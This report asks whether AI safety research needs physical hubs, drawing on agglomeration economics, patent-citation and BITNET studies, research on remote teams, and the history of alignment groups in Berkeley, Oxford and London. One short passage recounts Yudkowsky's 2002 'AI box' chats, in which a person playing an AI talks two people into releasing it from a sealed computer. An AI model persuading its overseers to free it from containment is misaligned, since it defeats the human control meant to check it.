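# Does AI safety research need physical hubs, or can it be done remotely worldwide?

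## What a research hub is, and three questions about distance

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems trustworthy and keeping them from doing serious harm. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying what goes on inside them, and developing ways to monitor systems once people use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines alignment, the best-known part of the field, as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values.

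The field is small, and most of its technical staff work in a handful of cities. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts their number at about 620 full-time in 2025. The 80,000 Hours career guide *AI safety technical research* lists the San Francisco Bay Area, including Berkeley, and London as the main centres, with some openings in Oxford, New York, Pittsburgh and Boston. It adds that many laboratories increasingly allow remote work. In an old discussion thread, *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF*, one commenter counted 112 safety and policy roles on the 80,000 Hours job board, with 61 in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 everywhere else, including remote posts.

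In this report, a hub is a city or district where many people and organisations in one field work close together and meet often. Co-location is narrower and means working in the same building or city as one's collaborators. Three people who run experiments from adjacent desks are co-located even if nobody else in their city works in the field.

### Three questions inside one

Whether safety research needs hubs is really three questions, and people often quote evidence on one of them as an answer to another.

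The first question is how a place affects a person's work. If a researcher moves from Warsaw to Berkeley and keeps the same project and co-authors, does she do better work than she would have done at home? The second is how distance affects a team. If four people share an office and two of them are sent to another city, does the team do worse? The third is who is missing from both comparisons because they could not get a visa, had children at school, or did not know anyone, and what they would have contributed.

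The answers to these questions can differ. A researcher in Berkeley and one in London each live in a hub, but together they form a remote team, meaning a team whose members work in different places. Some studies count a different city as remote, and others a different institution. Five people who share an office in a town with no other safety researchers work together in person but outside a hub. So a finding that remote teams struggle is a reason for a team to work in one place, but not a reason to choose California.

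Requiring researchers to work in a hub can reduce the field's total output if too many of them cannot come. Suppose that 100 researchers each produce one unit of work a year wherever they live, that a hub would raise anyone's output by 25%, and that 25 of the 100 cannot come. If all the work has to happen in the hub, the field produces 75 × 1.25 = 93.75 units, less than the 100 it would produce with everyone at home. In general, if a share *e* of researchers cannot come and the hub raises the output of the rest by a share *g*, a hub-only field produces more only when (1 − *e*)(1 + *g*) is greater than 1, or *g* > *e*/(1 − *e*). If a quarter of researchers cannot come, the hub has to raise the output of the rest by more than a third.

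This assumes that there is money and supervision for everyone who wants to work in the field, which is doubtful. MATS Research, which runs a mentoring fellowship for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that the scarce resource was senior people able to supervise others, so even organisations with money could not take on many juniors. If the number of positions is more or less fixed, shutting people out leaves the field the same size but gives it fewer candidates to choose from and changes whose problems get attention.

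*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) is mostly about that last problem, though it covers policy rather than laboratory research. It proposes new regional hubs, in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo or Jakarta, in place of discussions centred on London, New York, Paris and Tokyo. This differs from both remote work and easier access to the existing centres.

### What nearness is supposed to do

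Economists call the concentration of people and firms in one place agglomeration, and the resulting productivity gains agglomeration economies. Here, "agglomeration" means the gain itself, when many people in one trade are in one place. Where there are many employers, people can change jobs without moving house and a new organisation can hire in weeks, and this part of the gain has little to do with ideas. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a post from a debate over whether the community around alignment should leave the Bay Area, gives an example. Its author and Oliver Habryka, who revived the discussion forum LessWrong, had each worked for four different organisations in that community, which the author thought was possible only because of the area's critical mass of like-minded people.

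Another part is the knowledge spillover, which is useful knowledge that reaches people who did not produce it or pay for it. A researcher who hears over lunch that the group next door wasted two months on a method can avoid making the same mistake. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* describes how its author, who had just begun a fellowship on building up the field, expected to find plenty of published material on which skills safety organisations needed, but found little. The important insights were in unpublished documents or in people's heads, and spread when insiders met by chance at conferences. A newcomer who wasn't at those conferences would have missed this spillover, but a better habit of writing things down would make the same knowledge available to anyone.

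Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, uses "tacit knowledge" to mean abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulae, diagrams or instructions. His example is the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, which expresses how slowly a crystal's vibration dies away. Physicists wanted a high quality factor for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported very high values, up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match that figure but never got past about 50 million.

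In the summer of 1998 some of the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Moscow team then spent a week in Glasgow, still without success. He came back the next summer, and after another week, including some 90 hours in the laboratory, the group measured a value above 100 million. They had mostly learned patience from him. They used to accept a value when a morning's runs agreed, but he would go on for days, varying things by tiny amounts. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread and spent half as long pumping air out of the chamber, so each attempt took less time. Such details would rarely appear in a published report.

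An earlier study by the same sociologist gives more reason to doubt that proximity is enough by itself. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed seven British laboratories that were building, or had built, a new gas laser invented in Canada. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone. They learned through visits, telephone calls and transfers of staff, and only four of the twelve links he traced between laboratories involved somebody moving for a long period. The British laboratories, except for one government establishment, told each other very little, chiefly because they saw each other as rivals. One could not machine its electrodes to the prescribed curve, although another British group had simply filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that perhaps six months and £2,000 were lost because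 the laboratories did not share what they knew.

Both cases strongly support meeting in person, but rather weakly support living in the same city. Three weeks of visits, spread over a year, were enough to settle a twenty-year puzzle. It is also unclear how closely laboratory physics resembles machine learning, where one group can send another its complete code and have it run the same way. But the code doesn't convey judgement about which experiment to run. The people MATS Research interviewed called this judgement "research taste", and the resulting write-up describes it as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate.

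Contact also produces trust. The Glasgow physicists believed the Russian result within days of arriving in Moscow, before anyone had reproduced it in front of them, and kept believing it through months of failure. Hiring in AI safety seems to depend on a similar kind of trust. According to MATS Research, employers most value having worked directly with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who has. Someone who does excellent work far away can still lack these connections.

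### Why a productive hub may add nothing

None of this shows that hubs make people better researchers. More able or motivated people move to hubs, and this selection effect could explain why researchers there publish more, even if the location does nothing for them.

In a hypothetical group of 200 researchers, the prolific ones write five papers a year and the steady ones write one. Moving doesn't change how much either kind writes. Half of the 200 live in the hub, and prolific researchers are more likely to have moved there.

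| | Prolific (5 papers each) | Steady (1 paper each) | Papers a year | Papers per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 75 | 25 | 400 | 4 |
| Elsewhere | 25 | 75 | 200 | 2 |

The hub's researchers publish twice as much per person, but flying more people in won't produce any extra papers. A funder who looks only at the last column will wrongly expect two more a year for each person flown in.

Stories about lucky meetings have the same weakness. *Location Discussion Takeaways* reports that Habryka would very probably not have started the new LessWrong without knowing a collaborator, Vaniver, socially in the Bay Area. But Habryka, and apparently Vaniver too, had gone there because two organisations they cared about were there. Two people that keen might well have found each other online.

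Comparing the same person's output before and after a move helps, since it accounts for how prolific they already were. But it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the hub, because people tend to move when something else is changing, such as a new job, a large grant, or a project that is about to succeed. Suppose a researcher who steadily publishes one paper a year wins a grant that pays for two assistants, moves to the hub to take it up, and starts publishing three. The two extra papers may be due to the assistants rather than the hub.

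A natural experiment avoids this problem by using an outside event that changes the distance between people for reasons unrelated to their ability. Suppose the hub's hundred researchers sit on five floors of one building, with the same mix on each, and a burst pipe closes one floor for good. The twenty people on it, 15 prolific and 5 steady, scatter to other towns. If the place adds nothing, they will still write 15 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 80 papers a year, or four each. If they fall to three each while the eighty who stayed remain at four, the place added about one paper a year to each person's output. The comparison with those who stayed is necessary because a bad year for the whole field would lower everyone's count, so only the gap between the two groups shows the effect of the place.

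Real events don't isolate the effect of distance so cleanly. Moving house takes weeks of work time wherever a researcher ends up, so the first year exaggerates the loss from leaving. Those who stay lose neighbours too, so comparing them with those who leave understates the loss. New air routes, which this literature also often studies, change the cost of a visit but not where anyone lives, so they are better evidence of the value of meeting than of the value of a hub. Airlines also open routes between cities that are already growing, and a careful study has to rule out that growth as the real cause.

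Remote teams have their own selection problem, which can bias comparisons in either direction. People put up with distance to work with an unusually good partner, which makes remote teams look better. They may also give routine, separable tasks to colleagues elsewhere and keep the difficult ones at home, which makes remote teams look less inventive than the same people would be in one room.

### Four kinds of safety work

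Distance matters more for some safety researchers than for others, because they need very different things to be able to work at all.

Theoretical research needs the least equipment. 80,000 Hours describes it as conceptual and mathematical work on how future systems might behave, in which many people spend much of their time proving theorems or building formal frameworks. One well-known problem, eliciting latent knowledge, is how to get a model to truthfully report the information it has. It is harder to say whether theorists need to talk in person. Collins held that even algebra rests on unwritten rules, but he chose to study experimenters because their know-how was easier to see, and he admitted that he did not know how to observe the same process directly among theorists. Theory also offers fewer jobs than experimental work, and most of the junior ones are probably in universities.

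Experiments on openly available models need computing power and an internet connection. The most important of these are open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), anyone may download and modify. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 37.6% analyse the internals of models. That work requires the weights, which a chat window doesn't provide, so researchers outside the companies must use an open-weight model or one they have trained themselves. Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability in question. A model that old is adequate for a great many research questions, but not for studying behaviour that appears only in the newest systems.

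Some work needs a laboratory's internal models or its staff. Engineers who build safety measures into a commercial product have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, facts or following instructions, and MATS Research concluded that this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". Company permission is more of a barrier here than distance, since an outside researcher across the street from an AI company can see no more of its unreleased models than one in Nairobi. Location still affects who gets access, because the jobs go mostly to people who can live near the offices. Casper and Mindermann list secure access for independent third parties among the research priorities, and such access could in principle be given to researchers far away.

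Work with governments ties people to capitals. The governance specialists in the MATS Research interviews, a smaller group than the technical ones, stressed knowledge of timing, relationships across party lines and how an agency really makes decisions, which newcomers pick up through internships and mentors and cannot get from reading. Public-sector jobs are also concentrated in one employer. Of the 386 public-sector postings in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, 215 came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. But even UK AISI has sought a base outside its own capital. *Announcing our San Francisco office* lists its reasons as the chance to hire more talent, work closely with its American counterpart and engage more with the wider AI research community.

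## Why researchers gathered, and the prediction that email would scatter them (1890–2009)

Long before anyone worked on AI, economists were asking why trades settle in a few towns. Alfred Marshall gave the classic account in *Principles of Economics* (1890). Sheffield made cutlery, he thought, mainly because the local stone made excellent grindstones. But once cutlers had gathered there, they had other reasons to stay. Workers could find employers who needed their particular skills. Small firms nearby supplied tools and materials, and could afford specialised machines because they had many customers within reach. People also learned the trade from each other. Its secrets were "as it were in the air", Marshall wrote, and even children picked up many of them without noticing.

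In a 2004 survey of theories about why cities make people more productive, Gilles Duranton and Diego Puga sorted the gains into sharing, matching and learning. Sharing covers anything too expensive for one firm, such as a specialised machine. Matching is the fit between workers and employers, and learning is the creation and spread of know-how. Email should reduce the local advantage in learning, at least where people can write the know-how down. It is much less help to someone who needs a machine, or to an employer who hires only on a trusted colleague's recommendation. Marshall expected cheaper communication to change the forces that hold an industry in place, and he saw that it could strengthen or weaken them.

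He did not say how close neighbours had to be. Thomas Allen, who taught management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measured the effect of distance inside research and development laboratories and published the results in his 1977 book *Managing the Flow of Technology*. He recorded which engineers and scientists talked to each other about technical matters and how far apart their desks were. About a quarter of those who sat next door to each other talked at least once a week. At ten metres the share was about a tenth, and beyond roughly 30 metres it was already so low that it hardly fell any further. Managers tend to seat people together when their work overlaps, which explains some of the decline, but Allen found that talk also fell off with distance among members of the same group.

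Researchers who study teamwork have since used his 30 metres as a boundary. Olson and Olson (2000), in *Distance Matters*, count colleagues as co-located only if their desks are within about that walking distance of each other, and the review *Mitigating the Effects of Distance on Collaborative Intellectual Work* treats anything longer as a challenge for a joint project. This standard is far stricter than sharing a city. Two safety organisations at opposite ends of Berkeley are well out on the flat part of Allen's curve, though their staff can visit each other without booking a flight.

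### Tracing local spillovers through patents

It is hard to tell whether ideas spread more easily within a city than beyond it, because conversations leave no record. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) instead used patents, which list the earlier inventions they build on, to test whether inventors draw more on knowledge from nearby.

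They took American patents granted to universities and companies in 1975 and 1980, and found the later patents that cited them. A simple count of local citations would have misled them. Semiconductor firms in Silicon Valley, for example, would often cite each other's patents even if their engineers never met, because so much of the industry is there. So for each citing patent they chose a control patent in the same technology class, with nearly the same application date, that did not cite the original. With these controls, they could estimate how often a patent in that field would come from the same place as the original anyway. They also ran the comparison without citations from the original patent's owner, since in those cases nothing had spilled over to anyone else.

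Citing patents were five to ten times as likely as control patents to come from the same metropolitan area as the patent they cited. Excluding self-citations, they were still two to six times as likely. The effect was weaker at the state level, weaker still at the national level, and faded as the cited patent aged. This pattern would be expected if people nearby hear of an invention first and others catch up later.

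Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, objected that the technology classes were too broad to supply good controls. Suppose one class holds equal numbers of optical and pressure sensors, and 40% of the optical patents but none of the pressure ones come from Rochester. Nearly all later patents that cite a Rochester optical sensor will also be for optical sensors, so about 40% of them will come from Rochester by coincidence. Only 20% of controls drawn from the whole class will come from there. The citing patents then look twice as local as the controls, even if nobody learned anything from a neighbour. When Thompson and Fox-Kean drew controls from much narrower subclasses, they no longer found significant localisation by state or metropolitan area, although inventors still favoured patents from their own country.

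Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005) replied in the same journal, praising their critics' careful data collection but defending their own earlier approach. Narrow controls have problems too. Many patents have no close match and drop out of the comparison, and those that remain may be unusual. A close match from the same town may also owe something to the same local conversations, in which case the comparison subtracts part of the effect it is meant to find.

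A year later, one of the critics found a way around this problem. Inventors supply some of a patent's citations, and patent examiners add others. Examiners have no particular reason to know what inventors in the same city tell each other. In *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, Thompson (2006) compared the two sets of citations within the same patent, so the technology was identical and he needed no control patents. American inventors' citations were 25% more likely than examiners' to match the patent's own state or metropolitan area. If 10% of examiners' citations were local, 12.5% of inventors' would be. This difference is much smaller than the earlier two- to sixfold one. The two comparisons are not quite alike, but Thompson's figure is probably more trustworthy. Local spillovers exist, but they are modest and weaken with time.

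*Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* repeated the matched comparison for American patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006, following each group for ten years and trying several definitions of a similar technology. It found that localisation grew after the 1980s, while email and the web were spreading.

### BITNET and the "death of distance"

Many people had predicted that communications technology would make distance unimportant. Olson and Olson trace the idea to Arthur Mee, who wrote in 1898 that adding sight to the telephone would abolish distance. Its best-known modern version is *The Death of Distance*, a 1997 book by Frances Cairncross, an editor at *The Economist*. According to its jacket, geography, borders and time zones were rapidly becoming irrelevant to business and personal life.

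Universities offered a good test of the prediction that email would scatter researchers, because they joined BITNET, an early academic network, at different times. BITNET let researchers send email, run mailing lists and exchange data files. The City University of New York and Yale joined first, in May 1981, and others followed over the next decade, so economists could compare universities that had the network with those that did not yet have it.

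Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, did this for electrical engineering. They collected 16,495 papers published in seven leading journals between 1981 and 1991, and followed every possible pair among 270 American universities, 36,315 pairs in all. For each pair and year they estimated

*C* = β*B* + α*X* + φ + μ + ε

Here *C* is 1 if the two universities published a joint paper that year and 0 if they did not, and *B* is 1 once both had joined BITNET. *X* covers measurable changes such as research spending and the number of doctorates awarded, φ is a constant for that pair, μ is a constant for that year, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. So β is the extra chance of collaborating once both are connected, beyond what was normal for that pair and year.

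Collaboration rose by about 40% once both universities were on the network, with most of the increase coming two and three years afterwards. It had not been rising before the connection. It also did not rise when only one university was connected, which is reassuring because the network could help them work together only if both were on it. However, the universities chose when to join, and without an outside event that set the timing, Agrawal and Goldfarb could not rule out every other explanation for it.

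The percentage also makes the change sound larger than it was, because so few pairs wrote anything together. The estimate amounts to roughly seven more collaborating pairs a year for every 10,000 connected pairs. Because a fixed set of journals publishes a fairly steady number of papers, the study could show only who was writing them and with whom, not whether engineers as a whole produced more.

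The gains were very uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb ranked the universities by their earlier funding from the US National Science Foundation and split them into top, middle and bottom groups of 90. Collaboration between top and middle universities rose by 133%. It also rose between middle universities, but it did not rise significantly between top universities or in any pair that included a bottom one. Total publications rose only at the middle universities.

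Contrary to the forecast, collaboration increased most between top and middle universities less than 100 kilometres apart, such as MIT and Northeastern University in the Boston area. Middle universities also worked more with distant top ones, but the effect was several times greater for nearby pairs. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that researchers at leading universities could now hand over data analysis or computing to people nearby, whom they could still meet when they needed to. Email supplemented those meetings and made large academic cities a little stronger.

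Many of the distant partnerships had begun in one place too. Agrawal and Goldfarb looked up the researchers' careers for 163 of the collaborations and found that a significant fraction had once worked at the same institution, most of them as professor and student or professor and postdoctoral researcher. But the network also served people without such ties. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) found that inventors connected with universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, and that new teams of inventors accounted for the increase.

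A study of individual life scientists gives a better idea of who benefited. Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, followed 3,771 of them at 430 American institutions between 1969 and 1993. They knew when each scientist's employer had joined BITNET, though not whether the scientist used it. They measured papers published, the average impact factor of the journals (a score based on how often other papers cite a journal), and the number of new co-authors. The results differed by the rank of the employer:

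| Rank of institution | Papers per year | Journal impact factor | New co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | No gain | +11% | No gain reported |
| 26 to 50 | +17% | No gain | +13% |
| Below 50 | +6% | No gain | About +7%, just short of significance |

Because of the network, scientists outside the leading institutions wrote more papers and had more coauthors, while those inside wrote the same number of papers as before but placed them in better journals.

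BITNET raised women's output by 13%, compared with about 2% for men, and women added 14% more new co-authors than men did. Ding and colleagues had expected this because women in science often have less freedom to move for a job, so remote contact helps them more. This is some of the better early evidence that communication tools help people who cannot relocate. But the women's papers did not appear in better journals, and Ding and colleagues suspected that the new co-authors mostly worked at lower-ranked institutions. The gains also varied by career stage. Scientists nine to fourteen years past their doctorate published about 16% more, and those in their first four years published in better journals, while the oldest gained nothing.

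The average effect is less certain than these differences. In the 2009 version, BITNET had no significant effect on scientists overall. The journal version, published a year later as *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, used a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions and found gains in both output and collaboration. The advantage for women and for scientists outside elite institutions appears in both versions. The University of Missouri–St. Louis (2011), where two of the co-authors worked, said in its announcement of the later paper that publications at the lowest-tier institutions rose 18% relative to the highest. The 2009 version instead found the largest gain at middle-tier institutions, and suggested that some scientists in the lowest tier were too isolated and short of resources to benefit much from a network.

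### The fading advantage of elite departments

If email made distant colleagues more useful, having brilliant ones next door should have become less of an advantage. Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?*, tested this prediction on economists and finance scholars. They compiled the careers of 3,262 people who worked at any of 25 leading North American universities between 1970 and 2001, and credited each article to the place where its author was working when writing it. Because many of these scholars had changed jobs, the study could separate a person's own productivity from what a particular university added.

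In the 1970s an economist who moved to one of the top five departments from elsewhere gained the equivalent of 1.68 pages a year in the *American Economic Review*, the field's leading journal, or 60% of the average of 2.79 pages. By the 1990s the gain had almost disappeared. Of the 25 economics departments, 17 made their members significantly more productive in the 1970s and five made them less productive. In the 1990s only two had a positive effect and nine had a negative one. In finance, the number of departments with a positive effect fell from 16 to four.

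Kim and colleagues checked four ways that people's reasons for moving, such as wanting a quiet retirement, might have distorted the comparison. None matched how output changed after a move. They also used factors such as distance from a person's undergraduate college to predict where that person was likely to work, then repeated the analysis with the predicted location in place of the actual one. The results were much the same.

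The benefit of having productive colleagues was strong in the 1970s but had vanished by the 1990s. Meanwhile, the share of articles by economists at leading universities that had a coauthor at a non-elite university rose from about 32% in the early 1970s to 61% in 2004. The university effect fell, if anything, more steeply for assistant and associate professors than for full professors, so younger scholars seem to have lost less by working outside the top departments than their predecessors had. Kim and colleagues credit better communication, which is plausible, but they did not observe who had email and when, and telephone calls and flights were getting cheaper over the same years.

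The best researchers still gathered at elite universities, perhaps for the prestige and the company, even though working there no longer made them more productive. Marshall's cutlers likewise stayed in Sheffield for reasons that had little to do with grindstones. The gap in average output between the top 25 universities and the rest widened over the three decades, and by the 1990s it existed almost entirely because the more productive researchers worked at the elite universities.

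This is the strongest evidence from the period that good researchers can work almost anywhere, and it comes from a discipline that, like theoretical alignment work, needs little equipment. Still, an economist who left Harvard usually went to another university, which provided a salary, a library and some colleagues. The study doesn't cover people who work alone or how beginners get into the field.

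### Four conditions for working at a distance

Economists inferred the effects of distance from publication records. Gary and Judith Olson, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, spent a decade watching people work together and were much less optimistic about working at a distance. They described nine company sites where a whole team shared one large room for the length of a project. At one of them, six software teams produced twice as much per unit of staff time as the company average and cut the time to market by two thirds. People overheard each other, noticed when someone was stuck, and joined or left conversations as the work required. The teams had also just learned a new development method and had no other projects, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the room.

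The laboratory evidence is cleaner and shows a smaller effect. Olson and Olson gave more than 70 groups of three people, who already knew each other, an hour and a half to design an automatic post office. Groups that worked apart with a shared editor and an audio link produced worse designs than groups in one room. Remote groups that also had high-quality video produced designs as good as those made in one room, but spent more of their time clarifying what they meant and organising the work. The sessions were too short to show whether this extra time would add up over months or shrink with practice.

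From this and their field studies, Olson and Olson proposed four conditions under which remote work could succeed. They offered these conditions as hypotheses for others to test.

Common ground is the knowledge people share and know they share. In a video conference between the American and Mexican offices of one company, the Americans were stiff and formal until the camera showed a fellow American on the Mexican side. Then they relaxed and started joking. People with a lot of common ground can manage over a poor connection, but those with little need video or, better, a trip to get to know each other.

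Coupling means how much the parts of a job depend on each other and how much talk they require. Drafting separate chapters is loosely coupled work, while designing a system together at a whiteboard is tightly coupled. The Olsons watched companies try tightly coupled work across sites, and the staff eventually rearranged it so that each difficult piece stayed in one place. One telecommunications company did maintain millions of lines of code with more than 1,000 engineers at four main sites, but the software's structure had hardly changed in over a decade, everyone knew who owned which part, and a newcomer needed about two years to learn what the others knew. In AI safety, running an agreed set of tests on a model looks loosely coupled, but working out what the tests should be does not.

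Olson and Olson call people's willingness to work together collaboration readiness, and equipment cannot make up for a lack of it. They spent several years encouraging AIDS researchers to share data over a network. Many of the leading scientists were not interested, because they feared someone else would use their data to make a discovery and take the credit. Clinicians who needed more patients than they could find alone were keen to share.

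Technology readiness concerns habits as much as equipment. A group that is not yet comfortable with email will not take to anything more complicated. Space physicists studying the upper atmosphere began with only a partial grasp of email, but after seven years and about ten major redesigns of their software, they were discussing live data from instruments around the world. Many more scientists could then take part, and Olson and Olson thought this especially benefited students, researchers outside elite institutions and those in developing countries.

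This last condition is now the most dated. In 2000, a team could spend the first half of an hour-long meeting getting everyone connected, and some of the Olsons' more pessimistic observations are about speakerphones. Fifteen years later, before the pandemic, *New Fundamentals for CSCW Research*, an article on the study of computer-supported cooperative work, called collaboration across distance "the new normal" in engineering, research and software development. But better video does not give people common ground or stop them worrying about credit.

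### Projects spread over several universities

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler tested whether being spread out hurt real research projects. For *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005), they asked participants in 62 projects that the NSF had supported in 1998 and 1999 what each project had achieved. Participants reported as many good outcomes from projects that combined several disciplines as from those with fewer. Projects that combined several universities were less well coordinated, and their participants reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing people together in person, through meetings and other means, reduced this disadvantage somewhat but did not remove it.

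Two years later they reported on a much larger sample of 491 NSF projects and found the same pattern. The more universities a project involved, the less its members did to coordinate their work and the fewer results they reported. Weak coordination statistically accounted for the poorer results, which suggests that a well-run project could avoid much of the disadvantage. Neither study shows that splitting a project across universities makes it do worse, since researchers may spread out because the project is difficult and no single university has all the skills. The studies also count two universities in one city as separate, so some of the disadvantage must come from having different employers, calendars and budgets, which would remain even if everyone worked in the same city.

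This can be true even though the economists lost nothing by leaving elite departments, because an economist can usually choose one or two co-authors and divide a paper between them. A large grant brings together several groups that may hardly know each other, so they have little common ground, and their tasks are tightly coupled. Cummings and Kiesler's later paper *Who Collaborates Successfully?* (2008) fits this reading, since it found that distance did less damage when the researchers had worked together before. The professors and former students who kept writing together over BITNET had that advantage, because they had got to know each other in one place before they separated.

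## How alignment research began online and settled in a few cities (2000–2021)

Many early contributors to alignment research knew each other only online for years, unlike the professors and former students who kept in touch over BITNET after meeting in person. Some of these contributors later moved across the world to live in the same city.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the field's oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong,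 and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, now better known as alignment.

### What people produced without meeting

Much of the early discussion took place on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran. In 2002 he used it to find people who were sure that no AI could talk them into releasing it from a sealed computer. Yudkowsky played the AI in private text chats with two of them, each lasting a couple of hours, and both let it out. He never published the transcripts, so others can't check how he did it.

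The institute also used the list to keep in touch with its supporters. In *The SIAI Voice*, a bulletin sent every other month, Emerson (2004) described the institute as "a nonprofit and community for humane AI research".

Yudkowsky then wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson and others. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* traces a genre of "rationalist" writing to the blog's comments section. In 2009 Yudkowsky started a separate forum, LessWrong, for people who wanted to reason better, and its regulars became known as rationalists. Many, though far from all, cared about AI risk.

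LessWrong also produced original theory. In its first weeks, Vladimir Nesov, a Russian contributor, posted a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays out $10,000, but only to a player who would have paid the $100 on tails. The puzzle is whether the player should pay once the coin has landed tails. Paying then seems pointless, because the player can no longer win the prize. But before the toss, a player who would pay has an expected gain of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while one who would refuse expects nothing.

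That August Wei Dai, a cryptographer in the United States, posted a theory under which the player should pay. An agent chooses the policy that would do best according to its original beliefs, then follows it whatever it later observes. This became updateless decision theory, which grew out of blog posts and comments by people in several countries and which alignment theorists still use. This kind of work suits a forum best because it needs no equipment and readers can check each step.

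Some theorists kept working remotely long after the hubs had formed. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) names two pieces of that year's public research as the most interesting. One was Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. Kosoy lived in Israel. Most of MIRI's research was private by then, so this example shows little about how much remote researchers contributed overall.

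Secrecy and unwritten conversation both limited what a distant reader could learn. Ruby (2020), in *The SF Bay Area*, a short history on the Alignment Forum, quotes a complaint that ideas discussed in person were far ahead of anything in the blog posts. Anyone who wanted a salary also had to seek work at organisations with offices.

### Donors, founders and the Bay Area

The Singularity Institute moved from Georgia to Silicon Valley in February 2005. Its announcement, which Ruby preserves, said that its executive director, its advocacy director and Yudkowsky, its research fellow, were all in the Bay Area. The institute expected the move to keep it in better contact with donors, whom it listed first, and to help it find team members and collaborators. It mentioned no particular laboratory or university among these reasons.

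The same reasons kept it there. When a LessWrong reader half-jokingly suggested working to save the world from a base in Thailand, where donations would go further, another replied that staff had to see collaborators, donors, board members and journalists in the United States. The second reader argued that the constant flights, lost time and jet lag would outweigh the savings from cheaper living.

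Even people in the area could have trouble making contact with the institute. *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* came from someone who was going to be in San Francisco in January 2011 and wanted to use a free Sunday to visit the house where the institute put up its visiting fellows. The house was apparently moving to Berkeley, but the visitor couldn't find an address. One reply joked, "nice try unfriendly AI", and another named someone to contact.

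By 2013 the institute had a research reason to be in Berkeley. MIRI (2013) announced an office two blocks from the University of California campus, where it could more easily meet professors and students. The university ranked first in the world for mathematical logic. MIRI shared the floor with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, and hoped the two communities would benefit from each other. MIRI was already working on the outskirts of Berkeley when it took the lease, so the university was a reason to move downtown, but it can't explain why the institute had come to California eight years earlier.

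Another organisation, the charity recommender GiveWell, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. It had recently begun working with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which GiveWell reported gave $2 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2012. GiveWell said it moved to work more closely with Good Ventures and to test whether it could reach more major donors in San Francisco than in New York. Neither reason concerned alignment, but the partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million, more than all of MIRI's other donors combined.

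The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016 because its founder, Stuart Russell, had been a professor there for thirty years. OpenAI started in San Francisco in late 2015. Its founders included Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator nearby, and Greg Brockman, who had just left a San Francisco payments company. Hiring must have mattered to them too, since many machine learning engineers lived in the area. The group of OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic in 2021 stayed in the same city. New organisations tend to start where their founders already live, so a place that has a few organisations tends to gain more.

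### Oxford and London

Oxford became a centre in much the same way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom already worked at the university when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005. Its funding was a gift from James Martin, a technology writer and Oxford graduate who wanted the university to study the century's great problems. Oxford philosophers also started effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and several of its organisations formed around them.

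DeepMind chose its location more deliberately. London was the obvious place to start in 2010 because two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had met at University College London. But Peter Thiel, an early investor, thought a serious technology company belonged in Silicon Valley, and Hassabis had to argue for staying. He said that British universities produced excellent scientists and that few companies in London were competing to hire them. He was arguing against joining the biggest hub, and the decision to stay seems to have worked. DeepMind remained in London after Google bought it in 2014, and the safety researchers it hired helped make the city a centre for alignment.

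Research needs explain some of these choices, but less than one might expect. If Bostrom had held a post in Toronto, or Moskovitz had lived in Boston, the field might have settled in quite different places. The hubs may still be useful, but the fact that the field ended up in Berkeley is a poor argument for being there.

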